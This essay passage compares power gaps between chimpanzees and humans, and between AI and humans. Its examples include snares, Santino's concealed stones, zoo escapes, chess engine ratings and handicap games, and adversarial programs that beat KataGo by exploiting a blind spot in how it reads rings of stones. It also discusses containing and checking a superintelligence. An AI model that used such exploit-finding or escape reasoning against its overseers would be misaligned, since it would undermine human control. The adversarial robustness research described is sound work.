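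A seventh attempt to disable a snare failed in August 2005. The top-ranking male, Yolo, noticed a bent sapling and gave an alarm call, and the others froze. He stirred the leaves in front of the sapling with a dead branch only 30 centimetres long, which did not reach the hidden wire. After two minutes a guide came closer to look, and Yolo left. Sugiyama and Humle (2011), in *A Wild Chimpanzee Uses a Stick to Disable a Snare at Bossou*, think a branch of more than a metre would have worked. Yolo recognised the danger from a visible sign, which most animals cannot do, but he did not find a long enough tool.

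Snare injuries are rare at Bossou, and Ohashi and Matsuzawa argue that the chimpanzees' own skill must be part of the reason. Officials also helped by banning snares in the core of the chimpanzees' range after one maimed a young female in 1989, and researchers remove any snares they find.

Injuries are much more common elsewhere. At Sebitoli, 26 of the 72 chimpanzees that researchers could recognise had deformities or scars from snares. In the Sonso community in Budongo, 14 of 81 had permanent hand disabilities in 2007, according to *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual*. Amati (2008), in *Snare removal by a chimpanzee of the Sonso community, Budongo Forest (Uganda)*, reports that about 30% of adults there were maimed, even though a team was removing some 220 snares a month. These figures exclude any chimpanzees that died of their injuries.

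Arizona State University's *ASU primatology, snare removal program supports chimpanzee conservation* (2024) reports that at Ngogo, another part of Kibale, snares caught 12 chimpanzees in the 14 years before researchers began snare patrols in 2011, and one in the following 12.75 years. By these counts, the yearly rate fell by about 91% (the university gives 79%). The chimpanzees were no cleverer than before, but people were now removing the snares. When a wire caught an old female called Tosca by the hand, the others crowded round and some reassured her, but none tried to free her. The primatologist Kevin Langergraber freed her by using a pocket knife to cut through the tree that held the wire.

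### Attacks on people

Chimpanzees sometimes attack people, and the outcome depends heavily on whom they meet. *Attacks on Local Persons by Chimpanzees in Bossou, Republic of Guinea* (Hockings, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2010) lists 11 attacks between 1995 and 2009. Ten were on children, most of whom had no adult with them. Four victims had very serious injuries, but none died. In all five cases where an adult chased the chimpanzee, it stopped the attack.

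By the usual calculation, five wins out of five show only that the adults lead by at least 34 points. The chimpanzees also chose their opponents. They mostly attacked children, which suggests that they could judge whom it was safe to attack, and makes the record a poor guide to how they would do against people in general. Much of the record may also come from one chimpanzee, Yolo, whom the researchers strongly suspected of most of the attacks between 2003 and 2007.

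The attacker's aim is often unclear, so nobody can say whether the attack succeeded. Yolo once went after a child's bananas, and some of the other attacks may have followed provocation, but Hockings and colleagues could not say why the chimpanzee attacked in at least eight of the 11 cases. The aim was clearer in Kibale, where one or more chimpanzees severely injured or killed eight small children between 1994 and 1998 and ate parts of the victims. None of those children was with a man at the time.

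Retaliation can reverse the result of a successful chimpanzee attack, and whether people retaliate can depend on their beliefs. People near Kibale killed chimpanzees in retaliation, but the victims' families at Bossou did not, because local tradition holds the chimpanzees sacred.

### Guns and dogs

Beliefs also affect where researchers can count raids. *From Forest to Farm* reports that people in Uganda, Tanzania and parts of Guinea do not traditionally hunt apes for meat, which has let chimpanzees survive close to dense farmland. The good records of crop raids therefore come from places where people have traditionally not hunted chimpanzees for meat. Amati notes that hunters in much of West and Central Africa commonly shoot chimpanzees and sell the meat.

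A hunt has a clear winner, because the hunter wants the carcass and the chimpanzee wants to live. Chimpanzees have some skill at avoiding hunters. *Higher convergence of human-great ape enteric eukaryotic viromes in central African forest* reports that hunters in south-eastern Cameroon described gorillas as easier to kill, because gorillas are large and move along the ground, while chimpanzees keep quiet and often travel through the treetops. But calculating a win rate would require a count of failed hunts, which hunters have little reason to keep.

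Even a high win rate would be misleading here, because the chimpanzee risks its life in each encounter, while hunters who fail only go home without meat and can try again. A chimpanzee that escaped armed hunters 95% of the time would have a lead of about 510 Elo points, larger than Ayumu's lead over the memory champion. Yet its chance of surviving 20 such encounters would be only 36%.

People with dogs and stones can overpower a chimpanzee without a gun. In March 2023, two 15-year-old boys and six dogs chased an adult male chimpanzee out of a mango tree near the village of Segou in Senegal and trapped him at the top of a fig tree. A conservation worker sent the boys home and drove the dogs away so that the chimpanzee could leave, according to *Savanna chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) crop feeding at Dindefelo, Senegal*. Four days later, a villager reported a dead chimpanzee in the same orchard.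 The outcome of the first encounter depended on a third person helping the chimpanzee, as also happened with the snares at Ngogo.

### Santino

The most inventive chimpanzee in the record of conflicts with people is Santino, who threw stones at visitors to Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. He was born in Munich in 1978, came to Furuvik at five and became the dominant male at 16. In 1997 keepers noticed that he was throwing far more stones than usual across the moat, and found five piles of them on the shore of his island. A keeper who hid to watch him saw him fish stones out of the water in the morning and stack them. The next year he began to break pieces off the island's concrete and add them to the piles. He was calm when he collected the stones, hours before he became agitated and threw them.

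*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) describes observations of Santino that began on the first day of the 2010 season. Visitors came in small groups with a guide who knew about his stone-throwing. Santino seemed to want to throw at people from close range, and the guide tried to keep them out of reach. Three times Santino put on a threatening display, and each time the guide moved the group back before Santino could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he strolled towards it with two lumps of concrete in his hand and no sign of aggression, stopping to pick an apple out of the water and take a bite. He threw when he came within range of the group.

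The next day he began with displays again, and the guide twice moved the group back. After the visitors had left, he fetched an armful of hay from indoors, set it down about eight metres from where they would stand, and put pieces of concrete under it. When the group came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw concrete from there without warning. He then threw two more pieces from behind a log. When the group left, he put more pieces under the hay, which he used 20 minutes later.

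Over those two days, Santino managed to throw on none of his five open attempts and on all four of his disguised ones. An overall record of 4–5, a deficit of about 39 Elo points, would not show that he changed his method when the guide's countermeasure worked, which is the most important fact about the contest. He kept using the new method. Over the season, the researchers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them from hiding places, and he never displayed before throwing from a hiding place.

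He hid projectiles only when no visitors were in view, and only on days when he had already seen some. Groups came irregularly before the main season, so hiding projectiles was less of a routine than his morning stone-gathering. Osvath and Karvonen conclude that he could anticipate people's behaviour before they returned. This prediction reaches further ahead than any in the looking experiments.

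The behaviour-reading objection applies here too. Santino could have learned that people back away when they can see stones, and that hay blocks their view, and Osvath and Karvonen accept that this could explain his behaviour. They are also unsure of his motive, since the hiding places may just have let him throw more pieces in quick succession. Whatever its basis, his prediction was good enough to beat a guide who was expecting him to throw.

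Santino's wins changed nothing outside the visits. Every evening the researchers cleared the island of hay piles and projectiles. People had built the moat, decided when the groups came and held the keys to his enclosure. In December 2022 several chimpanzees got out (apes have escaped from other zoos through keepers' mistakes), and the zoo had some of them shot, including Santino. He had been winning single encounters for 25 years, but people had designed the place and could end the contests whenever they thought it necessary.

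### Harm without an opponent

Most of what people do to chimpanzees is not a contest, even an unequal one. In the 1960s and 1970s, loggers destroyed half the trees across almost all of what is now the Sebitoli chimpanzees' range. The loggers wanted timber and did not need to predict or outwit the chimpanzees, who could not have stopped them. Farmland and other human land use now occupy 32 of the 39 kilometres along the range's border, and a main road runs through the middle of the range.

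A win rate leaves all this out because it counts only encounters. Suppose chimpanzees succeed in 90 of 100 raids on a farm, which gives them a rating lead of about 380 points, and a company then cuts down half their forest. If they keep raiding with the same success, their rating will not change, although the land may now feed only half as many of them. Their rating could even rise if hunger made them bolder.

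Clearing forest also creates many of the contests. *As forests vanish, chimpanzees are turning into human threat in Kagadi* (Serugo, 2026) reports that the two species used to keep apart around Muhorro in western Uganda, but the loss of natural forest has driven chimpanzees into villages, gardens and trading centres. A researcher who began counting contests there now would find chimpanzees winning food from people quite often, and might mistake an effect of forest loss for a sign of strength.

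Even a successful raid can harm chimpanzees in ways they cannot detect. Many of the Sebitoli chimpanzees have deformities from birth, and Krief and colleagues suspect that farm chemicals on the crops the animals eat may be one cause. Farmers did not plan any such harm. A chimpanzee can learn to fear a dog or a bent sapling, but nothing it sees or smells in the field would connect the maize it eats with a deformity in an infant born months later.

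Chimpanzees can succeed in encounters with people while their community declines, as happened at Bossou. The chimpanzees there took crops in front of people, broke snares and sent children running. For years the community had around 20 members. In 2002 a flu-like epidemic killed five and began a decline that never reversed, and by 2025 only three were left, according to *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use*. The 786 raids date from the years just after the epidemic, when the community at one point fell to 12. Nobody had set out to defeat the chimpanzees, and whatever the source of the infection, nobody could have foreseen the outcome from a count of raids.

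Musk's remark that people seldom go into the forest to meddle with chimpanzees is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Most people have never deliberately harmed chimpanzees, yet every kind of great ape is endangered. Hockings and colleagues cite a 2002 forecast that by 2030 less than a tenth of great ape habitat in Africa would be free of disturbance from roads, mines, logging and farms. The difference in power that matters most to chimpanzees is people's ability to change the land chimpanzees live on, which people can do, individually or as a civilisation, without ever meeting one.

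## How far machines are ahead of people where it can be measured

Machines already beat every person in some narrow fields, although no superintelligence exists to test. Chess is the most useful of these fields because it has ratings, handicaps and a record of every move. Researchers can apply both contest and prediction measures to the same games.

### Two separate sets of ratings

Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Chess programs have much higher ratings. Schüle's *CEGT* (2026) lists the program Stockfish 18 at 3612 for standard chess on one processor. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026), from another group of testers, rates the same program at 3829 in one form of chess with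 shuffled starting positions and at 4093 in another.

These ratings are 808, 1,025 and 1,289 points above Carlsen's. He could expect to score one point in about 106 games at the smallest gap and one in about 1,670 at the largest.

The leads differ so much mainly because each list has its own zero point. Dragon 3.3 is 95 points behind Stockfish 18 on both shuffled-chess lists, although both engines are rated 264 points lower on one list than on the other. Each list measures the differences between engines well, but engines mostly play engines and people mostly play people, much like the ten chimpanzees and ten people who never meet. In 2000, a Swedish association that tests chess programs calibrated its list using games against people, but today's engines are far stronger than the ones that played those games.

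People have occasionally played engines without a handicap. The grandmaster Andrew Tang scored one win and six draws in 44 games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. That score, 4 out of 44, corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points for Leela. Against a current engine, a grandmaster would probably score so little that the match would give little more than a lower bound on the gap.

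### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicap games provide a better link because both sides win some of them. The Leela project runs versions of its program on the website Lichess that start with a piece missing. These versions had played over a million games by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

The table shows some of the results. Aleksandr Lenderman's come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), Awonder Liang's from its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Jeffery Xiong's and Felix Xie's from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and Nakamura's from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. "3 min + 2 s" means that a player has three minutes for the game and gains two seconds with each move. The lead is how far Leela, playing with the handicap, was ahead, so a negative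 number means the human did better.

| Human side | Leela plays without | Time limit | Leela's score | Leela's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | a knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 | 280 |
| Liang, fast games | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8 of 10 | 241 |
| Liang, other games | a knight | slower | 1.5 of 4 | −89 |
| Nakamura | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14 of 16 | 338 |
| Nakamura | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 | 130 |
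| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 | 195 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | a rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 | 155 |
| Xie | a queen (Xie lacks a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 32 of 57 | 43 |
| Xiong | a queen (Xiong lacks a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 | −62 |

Nakamura also drew a match at even faster speed in which Leela played without a queen. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the project offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore the program over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed. Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost on his first day and won the prize only after further attempts. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the program, because it kept the position closed and they had to find a way through.

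As with Ayumu's numerals, the time limit can decide who wins. Liang won none of his ten fast games at knight odds but lost none of the four slower ones. According to a message quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 at knight odds with one game left in an eight-game match at full classical speed, so he must have at least tied. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on his home computers, wrote that he expected Nakamura to be about level at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Another forum member doubted that anyone could gain 338 points from the extra minutes.

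The results at rook odds suggest that such a gain is possible. Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters, but at 2321 in Jerusalem, where it moved just as fast. The difference of almost 600 points therefore comes mostly from people having more time to think. Kaufman notes that the usual estimate of this gain is about 500 points and suggests that handicaps widen it. But Leela also did better against stronger opponents. In Jerusalem it performed at 2417 against titled players and, by subtraction, at about 2210 against the rest. Using only the titled players reduces the difference to 492 points, so handicaps may not widen it at all.

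This dependence on the opponent breaks the rule that rating differences add up. It arises here because the program is set to treat every opponent as strong enough to score half the points with the extra piece, so it often allows a draw by repetition when it is losing. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

Kaufman estimates that a classical game would be even for a human rated about 2600 if Leela gives up a knight, about 2400 if it gives up a rook and perhaps 2000 if it gives up two knights. He also estimates that a missing knight is worth about 3 times as much as one particular pawn, and a missing rook about 4 times. The ratings therefore fall by about 200 points for each such pawn's worth of handicap. Nakamura's matches fit this quite well. He did 208 points better with an extra rook than with an extra knight, though he had the advantage of moving first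 in eight of the 14 rook games, and Kaufman had upgraded the hardware.

If the same rate held down to no handicap, Leela would have a rating of about 3,200 against people, about 400 points above Carlsen. Unlike the leads of 808 to 1,289 points, this figure comes from games between people and a machine. Leela moved quickly on one home computer, playing up to 12 games at once, while its opponents had 90 minutes each. But nobody has tested whether the rate stays constant as the handicap shrinks, and Kaufman based his estimates partly on these same results. Playing two equal engines against each other, with one missing a rook, would not show how many rating points a rook is worth for engines, because the one with the extra rook would win practically every time.

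The fair handicap also depends on how the program is trained and how it searches. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early report on the project, put the queen-for-knight version at about 2250 on Lichess's scale for games of about ten minutes. In 2026 Kaufman put it at about 2800 on the site's scale for faster games. The two scales differ, but much of the rise is real. The developers had trained networks for games with missing pieces and changed how the program searches when it is behind. Every move in such a position loses against a perfect opponent, so a program that looks only for the objectively best move has no basis for choosing one that is hard to answer over one that is easy. To win, it has to choose the moves that people are most likely to answer badly.

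### Good moves and lost games

People can predict many of an engine's moves. When one side captures a piece, for example, the other usually recaptures, as any club player can foresee. Suppose a grandmaster could name an engine's exact move in half of all positions, each with 30 legal moves. The grandmaster would score about 1.5 bits per move, far more than apes scored in tests with two options. Yet the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be about one in a trillion. Even a forecaster who was right 90% of the time would do so in only 1.5% of games.

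Choosing a different move from the engine often does no harm, since several moves may be equally good. It is more informative to measure how much each move lowers the player's expected score. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, adds up these drops over a game, as estimated by an engine. In 56 world championship games, Carlsen's moves lowered his expected score by a total of 0.41 points per game, or less than a hundredth of a point per move.

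Such small losses are enough to lose most games against an opponent that makes no mistakes. A player who starts with an expected score of 0.5 and loses 0.41 ends with 0.09, a deficit of about 400 Elo points, though this conversion is rough. In a larger set of 1,187 elite games, Carlsen's mistakes lowered his expected score by a total of 0.66 points per game. That is more than the 0.5 he started with, which is possible only because his opponents' mistakes kept raising it again.

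In the Jerusalem games, nobody who started a rook ahead against Leela won with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess calculates it from Stockfish's evaluations. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. Most of their moves were good, but Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually made one serious error, followed by smaller ones.

In Ismail's data on games between engines, the best version of Stockfish had an average loss of −0.29 points per game. The loss is negative because the engine judging the games rated Stockfish's position higher, on average, after a move than before it. Ismail takes this as a sign that Stockfish was stronger than its judge. The same pattern is expected in the Deep Blue thought experiment when a stronger player makes surprising moves. The negative average doesn't show that Stockfish was efficient relative to the judge, because some of the moves the judge marked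 down could still have been real mistakes.

### From beginner to champion to perfect play

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding uses chess to question the idea that all people are close together on a long scale of intelligence. He puts an early beginner at about 300 points, Carlsen's highest rating at 2882 and the best possible play at around 3600. The gap from beginner to champion is about 2,500 points, while the gap from champion to perfect play is only about 700, similar to that between a strong amateur and the champion. The scale he criticises puts the village idiot at 90, Einstein at 100 and future AI hundreds of points higher, which implies that the gap from champion to perfect play should be much larger than the gap from beginner to champion.

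Vinding says a 700-point deficit corresponds to a winning percentage of about 1.5. The Elo formula gives 1.7%, or 1.6% for the unrounded difference of 718 points. These figures are expected scores, which count a draw as half a win, rather than shares of games won. A player could therefore reach 1.7% by drawing about one game in 30 and losing the rest.

Stockfish 18 is already rated above 3600, Vinding's estimate for perfect play, on all three lists, and strong engines still beat one another. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) reports that the April 2026 final of a leading engine championship ended 59–41, which put the winner about 63 rating points ahead. These results do not prove that the ceiling is higher than Vinding thought, since a rating of 3600 may represent different strengths on different lists. But they do mean that nobody can calculate the distance from Carlsen to perfect play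 by subtracting a human rating from an engine rating.

Vinding's ordering is more robust than his numbers. Even the largest of the three leads, 1,289 points, is about half the distance from beginner to champion. The ordering would be wrong only if perfect play were more than 2,500 points above Carlsen, who would then be expected to score less than one point in a million games against it.

Vinding also makes an argument that does not depend on ratings. Computers could beat a human novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after available computing power had grown about a million times. This again suggests that the human range in chess is wide. However, it measures how much work it took to build a machine that crossed the range, which depends on the methods programmers had at the time.

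A wide range of chess ratings is also weak evidence of a wide range of intelligence. A beginner rated 300 has barely learned the game, while Carlsen has played it since childhood, so much of the 2,500-point gap between them comes from training. Training also raised people's results on Ayumu's task by 600 points or more. The scale Vinding criticises is meant to describe what different minds are capable of, and a beginner's first games show little about that.

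The shorter distance above Carlsen has a different problem, because the rules of chess partly determine it. If the best human could draw one game in 30 against any opponent, no opponent could lead by more than about 708 points, however intelligent it was. A figure near 700 may therefore reflect how often a careful player can reach a draw. Similarly, many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but this doesn't show that they have reached the limit of intelligence.

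The handicap games suggest that an engine that seems close to this ceiling can still get much better at beating people from a bad position. An engine that already takes 98 points out of 100 from a champion on even terms can gain at most two more by improving. The same engine may lose most of its games when it starts without a queen, so improvements show up clearly. Kaufman expects the handicap programs to keep improving much faster than engines can at standard chess.

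Vinding grants that chess is a limited game and does not represent all abilities. But it shows that being far better than the best person at something need not mean that the remaining improvement is larger than the human range. Whether business, war or scientific research is similar depends on whether new strategies keep raising the best achievable result. Chess cannot provide evidence on that because its board and rules are fixed.

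### Checking an answer one could not have found

People can learn from machines that beat them. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 with some moves that astonished commentators, and human players have since studied its games for ideas. Ismail notes that all elite chess players now prepare with engines, so the moves that engines rate highest are widely known and often lead to draws. People can recognise the value of these moves and use them, even though they could not have found many of them unaided.

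Mathematics has a clearer example. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move the points of a space. A rule's "Jacobian determinant" measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and is not zero, another polynomial rule can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

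The check takes only two steps. Someone calculates the determinant and finds that it is a nonzero constant, then shows that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be undone. A person can do both without any idea how to find such a rule.

The counterexample therefore does not meet Yudkowsky's definition of strong uncontainability. People had not found it in decades of trying, but they could recognise it as a solution at once, unlike the person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner.

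Chimpanzees have at most a weak equivalent. Those at Bossou recognise the bent sapling of a human snare as dangerous before it has caught anyone. But they may have learned this from seeing snares go off, and a trap of a new design might not alarm them. A mathematician can check a rule unlike any seen before, because the same method of calculation applies to every rule. A chimpanzee can also notice that a room has become cooler, and so tell that something worked, but so could the person from 1517 once the air conditioner was running.

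An experimenter could look for a closer equivalent by showing a chimpanzee two finished devices for getting food, one working and one faulty, and letting it choose before either moves. The devices would have to be too difficult for the chimpanzee to invent, and new on every trial so it couldn't learn which shapes work. If it chose the working device more often than chance, it would be recognising solutions it could not have invented.

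If chimpanzees failed at tasks like the Jacobian check and people kept succeeding, people could do something with a superintelligence that chimpanzees can't do with people, which is to ask for solutions in a form they can check and refuse the others. How much this helps depends on the field. People can say beforehand exactly what counts as a solution in mathematics, but they can't do so for a plan to reorganise an economy, and no short calculation would tell them whether the plan would work. Checking is harder even in chess than in the Jacobian case, since a person can verify a forced checkmate in three moves but may need another engine to judge a sacrifice that pays off 30 moves later.

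A check also covers only the property someone thought to test. A chimpanzee in a maize field at Sebitoli can correctly judge that the maize is good to eat without taking into account the farm chemicals on it. Likewise, people could confirm that an AI's design does what they asked for and still miss an effect they did not know to look for.

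## Errors of the stronger side that the weaker side can use

Someone who loses almost every game to a stronger player may still know of a mistake that player keeps making. Efficiency, the strictest of the measures, requires that the stronger side make no error the weaker side could systematically predict. One such error is enough to show that the stronger side is not efficient, however one-sided the record of wins.

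### Zoo escapes

Zoos are a natural place to look for exceptions on the human side, because keepers want the animals to stay in and the animals have years to watch them. On 10 April 2014, a chimpanzee at the Kansas City Zoo leaned a branch about six feet long against the wall of its enclosure and climbed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Chimps break loose, briefly, at Kansas City Zoo* (2014) reports that as many as seven chimpanzees got up the wall and three came down on the other side before staff lured them back with food. KPBS's *Chimpanzees Build Makeshift Ladder, Break Free From Zoo Enclosure* (2019) describes a similar escape at Belfast Zoo in February 2019. A keeper told the Associated Press that storms had weakened the trees, which let the chimpanzees break off branches and make a ladder. One walked down a path outside, and they all went back in by themselves.

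Accounts from Kansas City differ on how the chimpanzee got its ladder. A spokeswoman said it broke the limb off a tree, according to CBS News' *Chimpanzees get loose at Kansas City Zoo*. The zoo's director said it had "either found or broke off" the branch, according to Burnes's *Seven Chimpanzees Use Ingenuity To Escape Their Enclosure*. The Associated Press (2014) described a fallen log. If the chimpanzee found a log lying near the wall, it came across the opportunity by chance. Breaking off a limb and propping it up takes a plan, but the chimpanzee only has to make a prediction about the branch and the wall, and doesn't need to expect that the keepers have overlooked anything. Two weeks before the Belfast escape, a red panda got out of the same zoo when its electric fences failed, presumably without having predicted the fault.

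Preparation or repetition would be better evidence that a chimpanzee had predicted an error. It might hide a branch until the keepers had gone indoors, or get out again after they had changed the enclosure. Neither escape involved either, and Kansas City kept its chimpanzees off display the next day while crews inspected the trees. Santino comes closer, since he hid his concrete before the visitors returned and repeatedly benefited from the guide's misjudgement of when it was safe to approach.

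An animal can also benefit from an error with hardly any forecasting. Suppose a keeper forgets to lock a door on one day in 500, and a chimpanzee tries the handle every morning. It will get out about once every 16 months without knowing in advance which day the door will be unlocked. Trying the handle takes almost no effort, so the habit is worthwhile even though each attempt will almost certainly fail. An observer could not tell from the escape whether the chimpanzee expected keepers to be forgetful or just liked trying the handle.

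An escape also does not prove that the keepers made an error by their own preferences, which are the standard for instrumental efficiency. A zoo that cared only about preventing escapes could cut down every tree in the enclosure. If it keeps the trees because chimpanzees live better with them, it may reasonably accept an escape every few decades. Similarly, a farmer who sleeps through a raid on the maize may value the sleep more than the maize. The tree inspection suggests that the Kansas City staff thought they had missed something, although the director blamed clever chimpanzees, not careless keepers.

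### When the weaker party has no view

As with the goldfish, when the weaker party predicts nothing, the stronger party is automatically efficient relative to it, so that efficiency is uninformative. Even people who are wrong about everything are efficient relative to a rock. A toddler who does not know the rules of chess cannot predict a grandmaster's blunders or a beginner's, so both players are efficient relative to the toddler.

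Chimpanzees form no relevant expectations about most human activities. A fund manager who loses all the clients' money is efficient relative to a chimpanzee, because the chimpanzee has no estimate of share prices and cannot think of a better investment. Suppose that a researcher listed 100 domains and found that chimpanzees form relevant expectations in ten of them and can predict people's errors in two. By the definition, people would be efficient in 98 of the 100. If the researcher counted only the domains where chimpanzees form expectations, people would be efficient in eight out of ten. The first figure would also rise if chimpanzees became less capable and could no longer predict errors in those two domains, even though people had not improved.

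The RandomBlue thought experiment suggests detecting empty cases by replacing the stronger party's choices with random ones and checking whether the weaker party can now find mistakes. A club chess player would spot blunders in random moves, so it is informative when the same player finds none in Stockfish's games. The toddler would find nothing wrong with the random moves either, so that case is empty. A chimpanzee would probably notice if a person competing with it for food guarded an empty dish half the time, but not if a fund manager picked shares at random.

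People hold views on far more subjects than chimpanzees do, but there could still be subjects on which they have none. Nobody in 1517 had an opinion on how to design a compressor, so in that field even an incompetent modern engineer is efficient relative to the whole world of 1517. In the same way, a superintelligence working in a field that people had never thought of would be efficient relative to them even if it worked badly.

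### A blind spot in Go programs

People have views about the mistakes machines make in existing contests, and some of those views are right. Arbital advises an ordinary person to assume that a modern chess program will make no mistake that they could understand as a mistake, but the same advice about Go programs would have been wrong.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This training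 was a fairly direct search for predictable errors.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a KataGo that played without looking ahead. After a patch stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained against the patched version, exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

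The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. "Search" is the number of steps KataGo used to examine possible continuations before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Adversary's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | at least 1,009 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

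With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, it lost most of the games.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page of game records from the project. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The results form a circle: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single set of ratings can reproduce all four results, and the adversary's 623-point lead over KataGo does not show how it would do against anyone else.

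People can use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically any human or machine. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

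So people could predict a serious error by a program far stronger than themselves, but apparently only with help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had found the weakness. Finding it took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. Whether a machine is efficient relative to people therefore depends on which people and what tools they have. Likewise, in Kansas City one chimpanzee set up the branch and the others only had to follow.

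### Attempts to repair the programs

In response, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which an attack on a ring was under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo with only 32 steps of search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

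Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own defence, with more of this practice. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, because KataGo's developer suspected that the old design judged groups of stones too locally to cope with large rings.

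| Defended program | Search per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. Stopping an attack that stays the same is also fairly easy. But each defender learned to handle the attacks it had seen and then lost to a slightly different ring. People find the differences subtle and each ring about as easy to defend against as the last. On the behaviour-reading account, chimpanzees should fail in much the same way when the cues are new.

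KataGo had another weakness besides rings. A different attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes transformer layers with the older kind. It cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. KataGo has since released a transformer network, according to AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games. It is not yet known whether the new network resists a newly trained attacker, and the results for the earlier transformer are a reason for caution.

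People have also made progress through normal, sound play rather than tricks. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He had planned to avoid fights and secure territory, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). His first win made him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

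The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, could give KataGo nine and still win. The two played different versions of the program, and Pelrine's method might fail against the one Shin played. Still, the size of a fair handicap, and even which side should receive it, can depend on whether the weaker player knows about a particular error.

### Easy questions that leading models get wrong

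General AI models also make mistakes that people easily see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that need no special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each built around a starting question. The designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

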